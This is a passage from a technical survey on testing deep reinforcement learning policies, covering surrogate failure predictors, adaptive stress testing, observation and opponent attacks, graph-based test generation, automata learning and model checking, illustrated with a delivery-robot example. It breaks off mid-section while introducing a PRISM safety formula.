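Surrogate modeling replaces a slow simulation with a fast learned prediction. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that trains a small neural network on the policy's training log. The network takes the configuration of an episode, such as the layout of a parking lot, and predicts the probability of failure. Indago drops the earliest episodes from the log because an untrained policy fails in almost every configuration.

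In its recommended setting, Indago starts from a layout where the policy failed during training. It computes how much the predicted failure probability changes with each parameter, changes the most influential one in the direction that raises the prediction, and repeats this for 5 seconds (30 seconds in the driving task) before running the policy. The policy may have since learned to handle the original layout, but it might fail again if, for example, the car starts out facing the other way. Biagiola and Tonella also tried a genetic algorithm in place of this hill climbing.

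They tested a policy that parks a car, one that makes a humanoid walk, and one that drives around generated tracks in the simulator DonkeyCar. Each method proposed 100 configurations. The table shows the average number that made the policy fail.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uesato and colleagues' classifier with random draws | 13 | 1 | 5 |
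| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing because the failures it found were more varied, and their headline figure of 50 percent more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method is for hill climbing. In Parking, the two methods tied. Replaying the old training failures, the simplest use of the log, did better than both there and made the policy fail 31 times.

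Replay finds few failures when the finished policy has overcome its early mistakes. In a second experiment, with policies trained on easier configurations, replay found only one or two failures per task, while Indago found 3 in Parking, 12 in Humanoid and 10 in Driving. There were too few actual failures to learn from, so Indago's network here predicted how close an episode would come to failure, measured for example by how far the car strayed from the center of the road.

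The researchers also checked whether the tests were valid by continuing to train each policy on the configurations it had failed. Every policy learned to pass them, which is good evidence that the failures were avoidable.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by rewarding configurations for differing from one another as well as for having a high predicted chance of failure.

### DreamTest's learned simulator

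Indago's network sees only the configuration and the final result of each episode. The training log also records every observation, action and reward in between, and *DreamTest* uses them to train a world model, a network that predicts what happens next from the present state and an action. It scores a candidate configuration as follows:

1. It turns the configuration into a starting state inside the model.
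2. It predicts the action that the policy would choose.
3. It predicts the next state, the chance that the episode ends there, and the chance that such an ending is a failure.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.
5. It generates K such episodes with random variation and averages their scores.

The score of configuration c is

s(c) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ eₖ,ₜ fₖ,ₜ,

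where eₖ,ₜ is the predicted probability that episode k ends at step t and fₖ,ₜ is the predicted probability of failure there. Suppose the model gives a car a 20 percent chance of stopping at step 10, almost certainly in a crash (0.9), and an 80 percent chance of stopping at step 20, probably safely (0.1). The score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Neither the simulator nor the real policy runs during scoring.

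The experiments used the same three tasks as Indago's. Each method could run 50 configurations in the simulator, and only failures that were not already in the training log counted.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 0.5 | at most 4 | fewer than 1 |
| Best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

The advantage over other surrogates in Humanoid could be due to chance. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the trained world model but classified configurations directly, without simulating an episode. The quality of the ranking fell by more than half in Driving, from 0.393 to 0.177 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but hardly changed in Humanoid. The simulated episodes therefore help mainly in Driving, where failure depends on how the car takes each bend. In Humanoid, the starting posture largely determines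 whether the humanoid falls.

The savings depend on how slow the simulator is. *DreamTest* uses ten world models together, and each takes about 20 minutes to train for Parking and an hour for Driving. Trained one after another, the Parking models take 3 hours and 20 minutes. In that time, random testing at ten seconds per run could complete 1,200 tests and find about 12 new failures, nearly as many as DreamTest found. At a minute per run, it would find only two. Once the models are trained, ranking 3,000 candidates takes about 30 seconds, while simulating them all at ten seconds each would take more than eight hours.

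### The cost of a wrong prediction

When a surrogate predicts a failure that doesn't happen, the tester wastes just one simulator run, so weak predictors still help. Only 24 percent of the configurations that Indago's Parking network flagged were failures, but random testing finds about one failure in 100 runs.

A missed failure is more serious, because the policy never runs from that configuration and nothing in the results shows that it was skipped. Indago's network missed 83 percent of the recorded failures in Parking and 88 percent in Driving. Biagiola and Tonella accepted these misses because a search needs only some failures as targets. A search that finds no failures is therefore very weak evidence that the policy is safe.

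A surrogate can also learn outdated labels from training logs, because the policy keeps changing after each episode is logged. When *DreamTest* reran recorded Parking configurations with the finished policy, roughly 60 percent of the recorded failures became passes, and 20 recorded passes became failures. In Driving, 10 percent of all labels changed.

A search can get stuck on known failures even when its surrogate is accurate. A genetic algorithm using DreamTest's scores in Driving produced about 37 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of failures from the log. The algorithm had started its search from those failures. Drawing 3,000 random candidates and running the 50 with the highest scores worked better and gave the 12.2 new failures in the table.

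This casts doubt on Indago's highest count. Its genetic algorithm also starts from recorded failures, and Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure it produced, including any copies. They reported 42 failures per 100 configurations in Driving. *DreamTest* used the same type of network and search and reported an average of 0.4 new failures in 50 runs. The experiments used different training logs and rules for counting a failure, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

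### Adversaries and what they control

A failure predictor is used only to find starting conditions likely to cause failure, whereas an adversary interferes with the policy throughout the run. The main types of adversary differ in what they are allowed to change.

| Adversary | What it controls | What it cannot change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive stress testing | random events, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles | the policy and the laws of the simulator |
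| Observation attack | the readings that the policy receives, within a set limit | the real state of the world |
| Adversarial policy | the actions of an opponent | the rules of the game and the policy's own actions |
| Attack on a team | the actions or readings of one or more members | the policies of the other members |

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely failure, because testers can almost always find some way to make a system fail. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any driver to avoid it. The adversary tries to maximize the product of the probabilities p(xₜ | sₜ) over the whole run, on the condition that the run ends in a failure. Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ.

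The adversary is itself an RL agent whose actions are the disturbances. It receives

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance,
- a bonus R if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the system was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary loses reward for every unlikely event it uses. The penalty d gives it a signal to learn from before it has found any failures.

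In the delivery robot's case, the adversary controls whether the bridge slips. Making it slip adds log 0.01, or about −4.6, to the adversary's reward, and the robot falls. If the bridge holds and the tester sets d to 3 for a safe delivery, the total is about −3. With R = 0 the adversary would learn not to make the bridge slip, so R must be large enough that any failure gets a higher reward than a near miss. With R = 10, the total for a slip is 5.4. But the adversary cannot put the robot on the side path, so from the usual start it would never find the worse of the two faults.

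Lee and colleagues developed the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had access to the system only as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so their adversary could not observe states or set the disturbances directly. Instead, it chose the random seed at each step, and it could return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds. A tree search explored sequences of seeds, running more simulations of those that had earned high rewards and occasionally trying new ones.

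A variant, differential adaptive stress testing, runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary only when the system under test fails and a baseline does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. As with the validation policies that Kang and colleagues used, the baseline's success shows that the failure was avoidable.

The most likely failure is a good place to start repairs, but the system's failure rate also includes all the less likely ones. A thousand failures that are each a tenth as likely add up to a hundred times the risk. The ranking also depends on the probabilities the tester assigns to the disturbances, and a wrong model of other drivers will rank the wrong crash first.

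### False observations

Attacks on observations come from image recognition, where researchers found in 2014 that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method computes such a change in one step:

o′ = o + ε · sign(∇L).

Here o is the true input, L measures the network's error, and the gradient ∇L shows how that error changes with each input number. The method moves every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error.

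The correct label defines an image classifier's error, but nobody knows the correct action for a policy. Gross and colleagues describe a 2017 adaptation to RL that assumes the policy is already optimal, so the error measures how far the policy moves from the action it rates highest.

Suppose a robot goes forward when 2u − 3v is positive, where u and v are two sensor readings. With u = 0.5 and v = 0.3 the result is 0.1, so it goes forward. If ε is 0.03, the attack lowers u to 0.47 and raises v to 0.33. The result is now −0.05 and the robot turns. Changing only one reading by 0.03 would not have made it turn.

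Repeating the step several times with smaller changes gives stronger attacks. *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the one-step method and two repeated versions to policies for simulated walking robots. The effect varied a lot between robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, still earned a reward of about 1,500 under the largest changes, down from about 2,500.

These attacks treat each step separately, but a policy can often recover from a single wrong action, as Pang and colleagues found when they forced a car's steering. Causing a crash requires attacking at the right moments, so stronger methods train the adversary over whole episodes to find the false readings that lead to the lowest total reward.

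Such adversaries are difficult to use as tests because training them can fail. If an attack doesn't hurt a policy, the policy may be robust or the attack may be badly tuned. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that settings that work against one defended policy often fail against another, so it runs each type of attack with many settings. It also warns against averaging the results, giving an example where the mean and the median both favored a policy that failed catastrophically under some attacks. Where rare failures are unacceptable, it recommends ranking policies by how they perform under the strongest attacks.

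### Opponents trained to win

An adversarial policy acts in the same world as the policy under test, as an opposing player or another driver, and does not tamper with that policy's sensors. The tester freezes the policy under test and trains the adversary against it with ordinary RL, so the adversary learns to exploit that particular policy's weaknesses.

The best-known example is from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, even though amateurs could beat these opponents. They led KataGo into positions that it misjudged badly, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but games between two strong players rarely reach such positions. The delivery robot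 has the same problem with the side path, which it never visits by itself.

Designing a reward for the opponent can take a lot of work, so *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to do it. In a simulated sumo match between two humanoids, the model wrote four candidate reward functions per round, the researchers trained an attacker with each, and the model chose the best as the basis for the next round. The final reward, reached after four rounds and 32 calls to the model, first emphasized staying upright and shifted toward aggression as the attacker won more often.

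For automated vehicles, the opponents are other road users. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) reports that such agents have made vehicles fail in ordinary situations such as unprotected turns. It criticizes the usual practice of judging these agents by collision rates or delays, because these measures don't show whether a driver should be able to handle the attacker's behavior under any reasonable safety standard.

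### Testing teams of agents

A team of agents can be attacked in more ways than a single agent. If two delivery robots share the bridge, an attacker who controls one can stop it halfway across, and the other then has to deal with behavior it never saw from a partner in training. Even without an attacker, a small mistake by one agent changes the situation for all the others.

MASTest, a tool for finding functional failures in teams of agents, works similarly. It keeps a collection of test cases, changes the agents' actions at critical moments, and favors cases that produce new behavior from single agents or the whole team.

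Teams can also fail in ways that a single agent cannot. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, look for episodes in which one member gets much less reward than the others. They measure this with Jain's fairness index,

(x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N · (x₁² + … + x_N²)),

where xᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same. If two of three agents earn 1 each and the third earns nothing, the index is 4/6, or about 0.67, which is the failure threshold in one of the experiments.

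FairTest reuses much of STARLA's design, including the abstract states, the random forest and the genetic search, but adds each agent's reward to the forest's inputs. In a game where three predators chase one prey, it reported 4,523 unfair episodes for one of two training algorithms, compared with 883 for random testing. STARLA found only 202, and did worse than random testing in all six combinations of game and algorithm. One plausible reason is that signs of a functional fault do not predict an unfair split of rewards, so a search for one kind of failure can move away from other kinds.

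The size of FairTest's lead is doubtful. Every method supposedly had 18,000 episodes per run, but Wang and Xie report 20,592 failures for FairTest in a food-gathering game. They also write that FairTest begins each of its three rounds with 7,500 random episodes, and those 22,500 episodes alone exceed the limit. Either FairTest ran more episodes than the other methods or some of its episodes were counted twice.

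### Are the attacks realistic?

Zolfagharian and colleagues object that adversarial attacks create unrealistic states and test whether a policy withstands interference rather than whether it does its job safely. The usual reply is that a deployed system may face a real attacker, who will not keep to likely situations.

The objection applies more to some adversaries than to others. An opponent in Go can make only legal moves, so every position it reaches could occur in a real game. Adaptive stress testing includes likelihood in its objective, and its failures are as realistic as its model of the disturbances. An observation attack changes only what the policy observes, so the robot really does turn and fall, but ordinary sensor noise would hardly ever shift every reading in exactly the worst direction. STARLA is open to the same objection because it changes states in the middle of a run and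 sometimes shows the policy a state other than the real one.

The reply depends on how much access an attacker has. The gradient method needs the policy's internal weights, which an outsider may not have. The Go attack needed far less, because people who knew the trick could win using only legal moves. The reply is strong for a car on a public road but weak for a robot in a locked warehouse. Attacks may still give a useful warning there, because a policy that a small deliberate change can upset may also be sensitive to accidental errors. When GS and colleagues added random noise to a car's sensors, they found that such errors can do serious harm.

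An attacker can also make failures unavoidable or change which policy is best. The delivery robot's best policy turns at the start, takes the side path and never falls. But if someone tampers with its sensors so that the landing looks like the start, it turns on the landing and falls every time. A robot that always goes forward ignores its sensors, so this attack doesn't affect it, but it takes the bridge and falls once in a hundred runs. It is safer than the first robot only if tampering affects more than one delivery in a hundred. A tester who finds a successful attack therefore also needs to estimate how often it would happen to decide whether the policy should change.

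## Generating tests from a graph of the environment

A graph of the environment lets testers list the situations their tests have missed, something they can't do with fuzzers or adversaries alone. Each node is a state, each edge is a transition, and a test is a path along the edges. To exercise a transition that no test has reached, the tester finds a path that leads to it and forces the actions along that path.

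The table that defines the delivery robot is already a graph, with seven nodes and 11 edges. For larger systems, the tester has to write the graph down, explore the simulator to find it, or infer it from recorded runs.

### Node, edge and path coverage

Node coverage, the weakest criterion, requires the tests to visit every state. Two tests achieve it for the robot. Going forward three times visits the start, the bridge, the landing and the goal. Turning twice and then going forward adds the side path, the skid and the fall. These two tests exercise only six of the 11 transitions.

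*Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer, 2019) generates tests from a graph of a game's story and lists four stronger criteria.

| Criterion | The tests must include | Number for the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge coverage | every transition | 11 |
| Edge-pair coverage | every two transitions in a row | 17 |
| Prime-path coverage | every prime path | 12 |
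| All-path coverage | every path | unlimited |

The number of paths is unlimited because the robot can go back and forth between the start and the bridge any number of times. A simple path visits no state twice, except that it may end where it began. A prime path is a simple path that isn't part of a longer simple path, such as the route from the bridge back to the start and then along the side path to the goal.

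Four tests come close to full edge coverage.

| Forced actions | States visited | New transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| forward, forward, forward | start, bridge, landing, goal | 3 |
| forward, turn, turn, forward, forward | start, bridge, start, side path, landing, goal | 3 |
| turn, turn, forward | start, side path, skid, fall | 2 |
| turn, forward, turn, turn | start, side path, landing, skid, fall | 2 |

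The tests exercise ten transitions, twice as many as the policy can exercise on its own from the start. The only transition they miss is the slip on the bridge. Only the first test moves forward on the bridge, so the tester has to run it 230 times for a 90 percent chance of seeing a slip.

The four tests cover only ten of the 17 edge pairs. In a Markov decision process this shouldn't matter, because the next state depends only on the present state and action, but it does matter if the graph leaves something out. Suppose the robot can slip on the landing only after crossing the bridge, because its wheels are still wet. A suite could satisfy edge coverage and still miss this problem if its tests reach the goal only along the side path. Edge-pair coverage would require a test that crosses the bridge and then goes forward on the landing.

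No criterion requires testing a transition that is absent from the graph, so Ariyurek and colleagues also add actions that should not advance the game, such as trying to walk through a wall.

### Handing control to the policy

The four tests force every action, so the policy makes no decisions. They check only whether the simulator behaves as the graph predicts. To test the policy, the tester forces actions only up to a chosen state and then lets the policy act.

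The natural places to hand over are the robot's three boundary states:

- Going forward once leads to the bridge. The policy goes forward and falls in one run out of 100.
- Turning once leads to the side path. The policy turns and falls every time.
- Turning and then going forward leads to the landing. The policy goes forward and reaches the goal.

The second test exposes the side-path fault in a single run. Going forward twice would also lead to the landing, but one time in 100 the robot would already be skidding at the handover, and the test would count an unavoidable fall as a policy failure.

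With random starting states, it took 11 tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding the same fault, so the graph saves little testing in a world with seven states. It should save more in a large environment, where few random starts are close to danger. But the graph doesn't make rare events such as the slip any more common.

### Searching for a path to the goal

Most testers don't have a complete graph. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 paper that classified states as unsafe, bad and boundary, explores only enough of the environment to find one successful path and the dangers beside it. It uses depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible and then backs up to the last untried choice:

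1. It tries an action in the current state, repeating it to see its different outcomes.
2. When it reaches a new state, it continues from there in the same way.
3. When it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back one step and tries something else.
4. When it has tried everything in a state without success, it marks the state as explored and goes back another step.
5. When it reaches the goal, it stops.

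The successful path is called the reference trace, and it doesn't have to be the best path. A state on the trace is a boundary state if one step from it leads to a state that the search marked as explored.

The number of repetitions in step 1 comes from the same reasoning as in random testing. To see an outcome of probability p with confidence c, the search repeats the action

rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

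times. The paper sets p to the smallest transition probability in the environment. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the result is 22 repetitions. For the robot, with p = 0.01, it is 230.

The paper interprets the result as 90 percent confidence that the search has visited every reachable state. But the formula only gives the chance of seeing one particular outcome of one action. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repetitions produce all ten only about 30 percent of the time. If ten different actions each have one outcome with a probability of 0.1, the chance of seeing all ten rare outcomes after 22 repetitions of each action is about 35 percent.

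Correcting for this by dividing the 10 percent risk among 100 rare outcomes raises the number of repetitions from 22 to only 66. The harder problem is that the tester has to know p, which a black-box simulator doesn't reveal.

The search also stops as soon as it reaches the goal, so it may never complete the repetitions for actions on the successful path. For the robot, the result depends on which action the search tries first:

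- If it tries forward first, it usually goes straight from the start over the bridge to the landing and the goal. It never has to back up, so it finds no boundary states and produces no safety tests.
- If it tries turning first, it goes to the side path, the skid and the fall. It backs up, goes forward from the side path to the landing, and then reaches the goal. It marks the side path and the landing as boundary states, and testing the policy there exposes the side-path fault. But the search never visits the bridge, so it can't find the slip.

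Running the search again with the actions in a different order, or continuing after the first success, would reduce this problem but require more simulator runs.

The search can also wrongly classify a harmless state as dangerous. If the robot could enter a cul-de-sac whose only exit led back to the start, the search would find nothing new there, mark it as explored and treat the start as a boundary state, even though the cul-de-sac is safe. In Super Mario Bros., the researchers restricted the search to running and jumping right, which makes such loops unlikely.

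### Boundary, interval and action-coverage tests

The paper builds three test suites from the reference trace. Each test replays a sequence of actions and then hands control to the policy. The table shows the tests in each suite for the robot when the search tries turning first.

| Suite | How it works | States where the policy takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple boundary | follows the trace to each boundary state | side path, landing |
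| Boundary interval, size 1 | also stops one step before and one step after each boundary state | start, side path, landing |
| Action coverage, k = 1 | goes back one step from each boundary state and tries every action | bridge, side path, landing, skid |

The interval suite would also stop at the goal, but that test is invalid because the run ends there. The suite checks whether a policy gets into trouble slightly before or after the most critical moment.

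Action coverage reaches some of what the search misses, because one forced step away from the trace leads to the bridge. Such a step can also lead to the skid, where every policy falls. The paper discards a test only if it repeatedly reaches a state where the run is over, and the run isn't over at the skid. Some of this suite's failures may therefore be unavoidable. The other two suites stay on the trace, which has led to the goal at least once.

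The action-coverage suite also grows quickly. With five actions and k = 3, it contains 125 tests for every boundary state.

### Results on Super Mario Bros.

The researchers tested policies that differed in which buttons they could press. One could only run fast and jump to the right. Another, called right-complex, had the largest set of actions, including pressing up and down. After 80,000 training episodes, they gave each policy 40 actions per run to stay alive.

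In the simple boundary suite, the right-complex policy failed in about 38 percent of runs and the two-action policy in about 10 percent. These rates can be compared because both policies faced the same situations, but they don't estimate how often Mario dies in normal play, because the tests begin in dangerous places. The boundary states early in the level, which the policies had visited most often in training, caused the fewest failures. The interval suite also found failures near two boundary states where the simple suite found none.

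With only ten runs per test, chance still affects the results. In another experiment, the simple suite found failures at one boundary state while a larger suite containing the same tests found none.

Reward was only a rough guide to safety. Its correlation with failure frequency was −0.7, so it accounted for about half of the variation in failures, and after little training the safest policy also had the lowest reward.

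The researchers also tried to make the policies safer by changing the reward. They reduced the reward for progress, so that the penalty for losing a life weighed more, and added rewards for power-ups. After 20,000 episodes, the new policies failed more often than the old ones in all but one comparison. One explanation is that they had learned less, since they also earned low scores under the original reward.

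The policies did much worse in the game's second level, which has more boundary states. Even the safest policy failed almost every time at several of them.

### Replaying varied solutions to test performance

A policy can avoid every danger and still play badly. To test how well a policy plays, the paper uses a genetic algorithm to turn the reference trace into many varied solutions, called fuzz traces, each a fixed sequence of button presses. The algorithm inserts, removes, changes and appends actions, and sometimes joins the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. In the experiment, it produced 50 generations of 50 sequences.

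The algorithm favors sequences that earn a high reward, finish quickly and visit new states. The coverage part of the score for a sequence τ is

fc(τ) = |Cov(τ) \ Cov_prev| / max |Cov(τ′) \ Cov_prev|,

where Cov(τ) is the set of states that τ visits and Cov_prev is the set that earlier generations visited. The backslash removes the second set from the first, and the maximum is over all sequences τ′ in the current generation. (The printed formula has the two sets the other way round, which would reward a sequence for missing old states and contradicts the paper's own description.) Coverage has a weight of 2, compared with 1.5 for positive reward and 1 for avoiding negative reward.

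The tester then replays the first 20 actions of a fuzz trace, lets the policy take over, and compares its total reward with that of the full trace. The tester repeats this after 40 actions, 60 actions and so on. After 20,000 training episodes, no policy came close to the total reward of the fuzz traces. After 80,000, only the two-action policy exceeded it, and only when it took over early in the level.

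Losing to a fuzz trace is strong evidence of a weakness, because the trace repeats the same button presses whatever appears on the screen, but beating one proves much less. The method also needs little computation, since the search took minutes and the fuzzing a few hours on a laptop, while training took days on a computing cluster.

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search and boundary tests to another Mario level and to grid worlds, and used the fuzz traces as training examples.

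### Testing the decisions that matter most

If the whole graph is available, including the probabilities, a tester can reach a verdict on every state while checking the policy in only a few. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Test Where Decisions Matter* by combining tests with calculations on the graph.

For each state, their method calculates two estimates of the probability of staying safe. Wherever the policy's choice is still unknown, the optimistic estimate assumes the safest action and the pessimistic estimate assumes the most dangerous one. A state's importance is the largest difference in the optimistic estimate between any two actions available there. Before any tests, the robot's values are as follows.

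| State | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Side path | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Landing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Skid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method checks the policy's action in the most important states, the side path and the landing. The policy turns on the side path and goes forward on the landing. The method fixes these two actions and recalculates importance. Turning at the start now always leads to a fall, so the importance of the start rises from 0 to 1. The method checks the policy there and finds that it goes forward.

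After three checks, the pessimistic estimate for the start and the bridge is 0.99 and the optimistic estimate is 1. If the robot has to avoid a fall with a probability of at least 0.95, the method has proved that the policy is safe from the start, the bridge and the landing, and unsafe from the side path. It would need a fourth check, of the policy's action on the bridge, only if the required probability were 1.

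In a grid world with lava and slippery tiles, 33 checks were enough to determine whether the policy was safe in each of the 196 states. It met the safety requirement in 145 states and failed it in the other 51. When the researchers picked states to check at random instead of by importance, they had to check almost all of them. This policy had always started from the same place during training. A second policy, trained from random starting states, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

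The method also scaled to a drone that flies between buildings in wind, with 25,517 states. Of the five flight policies, the two built for the strongest wind disturbances were unsafe in 15 and 775 states where a safe choice existed. Ranking by importance cut the time for one policy from about 30 minutes to less than five.

The proofs hold only if the probabilities in the graph are right. Errors in the graph affect boundary tests less, because these tests run the policy in the simulator to see whether it passes. An inaccurate simulator would make the results of both methods unreliable.

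### Learning the graph from recorded runs

In a game with a limited number of distinct states, a program can build the graph while it plays. *Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that adds a node for each distinct state and an edge for each action. The tester can then use the graph to find the paths to each of a quest's endings.

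Automata learning goes further and infers a compact graph, including the probabilities, from recordings. A common algorithm, IOALERGIA, first arranges the recordings as a tree. Suppose one robot run goes forward three times and another goes forward, turns back and takes the side path. Both first move from the start to the bridge, so they share that branch and then split. The second run's return to the start appears as a new node because the path to it is different.

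The algorithm then merges nodes if what happens after them is statistically similar. A robot that has returned to the start has the same options as one that has just set out, so the two start nodes become one, which creates a loop in the graph. The algorithm also converts the counts on the edges to probabilities. If 990 of 1,000 forward moves on the bridge led to the landing, that edge gets a probability of 0.99.

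IOALERGIA is a passive method, meaning it learns only from the recordings it is given. An active method chooses new experiments to fill gaps in the data. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves that its active method converges to a graph equivalent to the true one as the number of experiments grows without limit. The proof doesn't guarantee a correct graph after any particular number of runs.

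Neither method works directly on a lunar lander, whose position and speed never repeat exactly. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with CASTLE, a tool that reduces each state to its most informative features, groups similar states into clusters and uses IOALERGIA to learn a graph from the clusters. CASTLE then calculates the best route to the goal in the graph, tries it in the simulator, and learns a better graph from the new runs.

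In four control tasks, CASTLE reduced between 210,000 and 560,000 recorded states to graphs with 213 to 1,122 states. The graphs were accurate enough to plan with, but their quality depended on the features. In Lunar Lander, a policy calculated from the graph landed successfully 81 percent of the time when a person had designed the features and 35 percent when the tool chose them.

A learned graph can contain only what happened in the recordings. If all the robot's recordings came from the policy under test, starting at the usual place, the side path would not appear in the graph. CASTLE's new runs wouldn't add it, because they follow routes already in the graph.

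### Comparing two policies from the same region

The 2024 version of *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* uses the learned graphs to compare pairs of policies, and Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes the procedure in detail:

1. It picks the ten most important clusters, in which the choice of action matters a lot and which a policy visits often.
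2. It refines the graph until it can steer the simulator reliably into a chosen cluster.
3. It steers a run into the cluster and hands control to one of the two policies, alternating between them.
4. It counts failures and stops when the two failure rates differ significantly or after 8,000 runs.

Errors in the graph do limited harm here. The procedure discards a run as inconclusive if the steering misses the cluster, and it uses the simulator to determine whether the policy fails.

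Muškardin compared two public Lunar Lander policies, one trained with the DQN algorithm and the other with PPO. Their average rewards were almost the same, 280 for DQN and 283 for PPO. Their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, and the PPO policy did worse in all eight. Two Cart Pole policies with perfect scores differed in six of ten clusters, and the DQN policy did worse in all six.

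The significance tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the procedure repeats the test after every run and stops at the first positive result, which produces many more false alarms than a single test would. All eight differences favor the same Lunar Lander policy, which is better evidence because it would happen less than one time in 100 if the two policies were equally good.

When both policies fail often from the same cluster, the procedure can't show whether the failures were avoidable.

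Learned graphs can also help select tests for a single policy. Tappler and Lorber (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, found that carefully chosen tests from a learned graph of Super Mario Bros. detected more failures but didn't necessarily activate more of the policy's neurons.

### When the graph becomes too large

Graphs grow quickly because every new variable multiplies the number of states. The 196 states of the lava grid come from 49 cells and four directions the agent can face. Two such agents on the same grid would have 38,416 combined states, and three would have more than seven million. Testers call this state explosion. Ariyurek and colleagues cite it as a reason that generating tests from detailed design diagrams fails for larger games.

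The usual remedy is abstraction, which treats similar states as one. The Mario search, for example, can ignore the time left on the clock. Pranger and colleagues used clusters for an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states. They tested 20 percent of the states in each cluster, then marked the whole cluster safe if every tested state passed and unsafe if any failed. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it gave up the guarantee. If one state in a cluster of 25 is dangerous, testing five misses it 80 percent of the time.

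An abstraction can also hide a fault by merging states that need different tests. Suppose a tester merges the robot's side path and landing because going forward is right in both places. A test of the merged state might give the policy control on the landing, where it goes forward and succeeds. The tester would then record the merged state as passed and miss the fault on the side path.

Merging also creates randomness that isn't in the environment. From the merged state, going forward sometimes reaches the goal and sometimes doesn't, depending on where the robot really is. Muškardin notes that mistakes in an abstraction can be hard to debug because they may show up only as apparently random behavior. They are even harder to spot in an environment that is already random. CASTLE partly corrects this by splitting a cluster when the same actions lead to different futures. With enough recordings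 from both places, it would separate the side path from the landing again.

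## Model checking a graph of the policy

A test shows what a policy did in one run, while formal verification aims to prove a statement about everything the policy could do. Some methods examine only the neural network, and others calculate how the network and its environment behave together.

### Proving properties of the network

To verify a network without modeling its environment, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier then determines whether any of those inputs produces a forbidden output.

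The robot from the sensor-attack example goes forward when 2u − 3v is positive. If the true readings are u = 0.5 and v = 0.3 and the sensors can be off by up to 0.01, the smallest possible result is 2 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.31 = 0.05, so the robot goes forward whatever the error. This one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. If the sensors can be off by 0.03, the false readings from that attack are a counterexample.

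Real networks stack many such sums and usually pass each one through a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Marzari and colleagues describe two ways to check such networks. The first translates the network and the forbidden outputs into logical constraints and uses a solver to search for an input that satisfies them all. The solver finds exact counterexamples, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

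The other way is to push ranges of values through the network layer by layer. This is faster, but the ranges can be too wide. Suppose two units in the network both carry the value x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but a method that treats the units separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and handling each half by itself shrinks the output range to between −0.5 and 0.5. Verifiers repeat this splitting, called branch and bound, until they reach a definite answer, which can also take exponentially many steps.

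In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues compare, range-based methods outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. The policies are fairly simple networks for tasks such as Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and aircraft control. Networks with a memory of earlier inputs are harder to verify, because the verifier has to determine which memory states can arise. If it allows impossible ones, it may report counterexamples that could never occur.

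Even if a proof covers each single decision, the system can still crash after a series of them. To cover a whole run, some tools combine the network with the equations of motion and calculate an approximate set of states the system could be in after each step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that the approximation errors often compound rapidly, because each step starts from a set that is already too large. Eventually the set may include a collision that the real robot would never have, and the proof fails even though the policy is safe.

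### Reading a safety formula

Probabilistic model checking avoids these growing ranges by working on a finite graph with known probabilities. The engineer writes the environment as a Markov decision process, often in the language of PRISM, a model checker. One line describes what happens when the delivery robot goes forward on the bridge:

`[forward] s=bridge -> 0.99:(s'=landing) + 0.01:(s'=skid);`

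The engineer also writes the requirement as a formula, such as

P≥p [ ¬unsafe U goal ].

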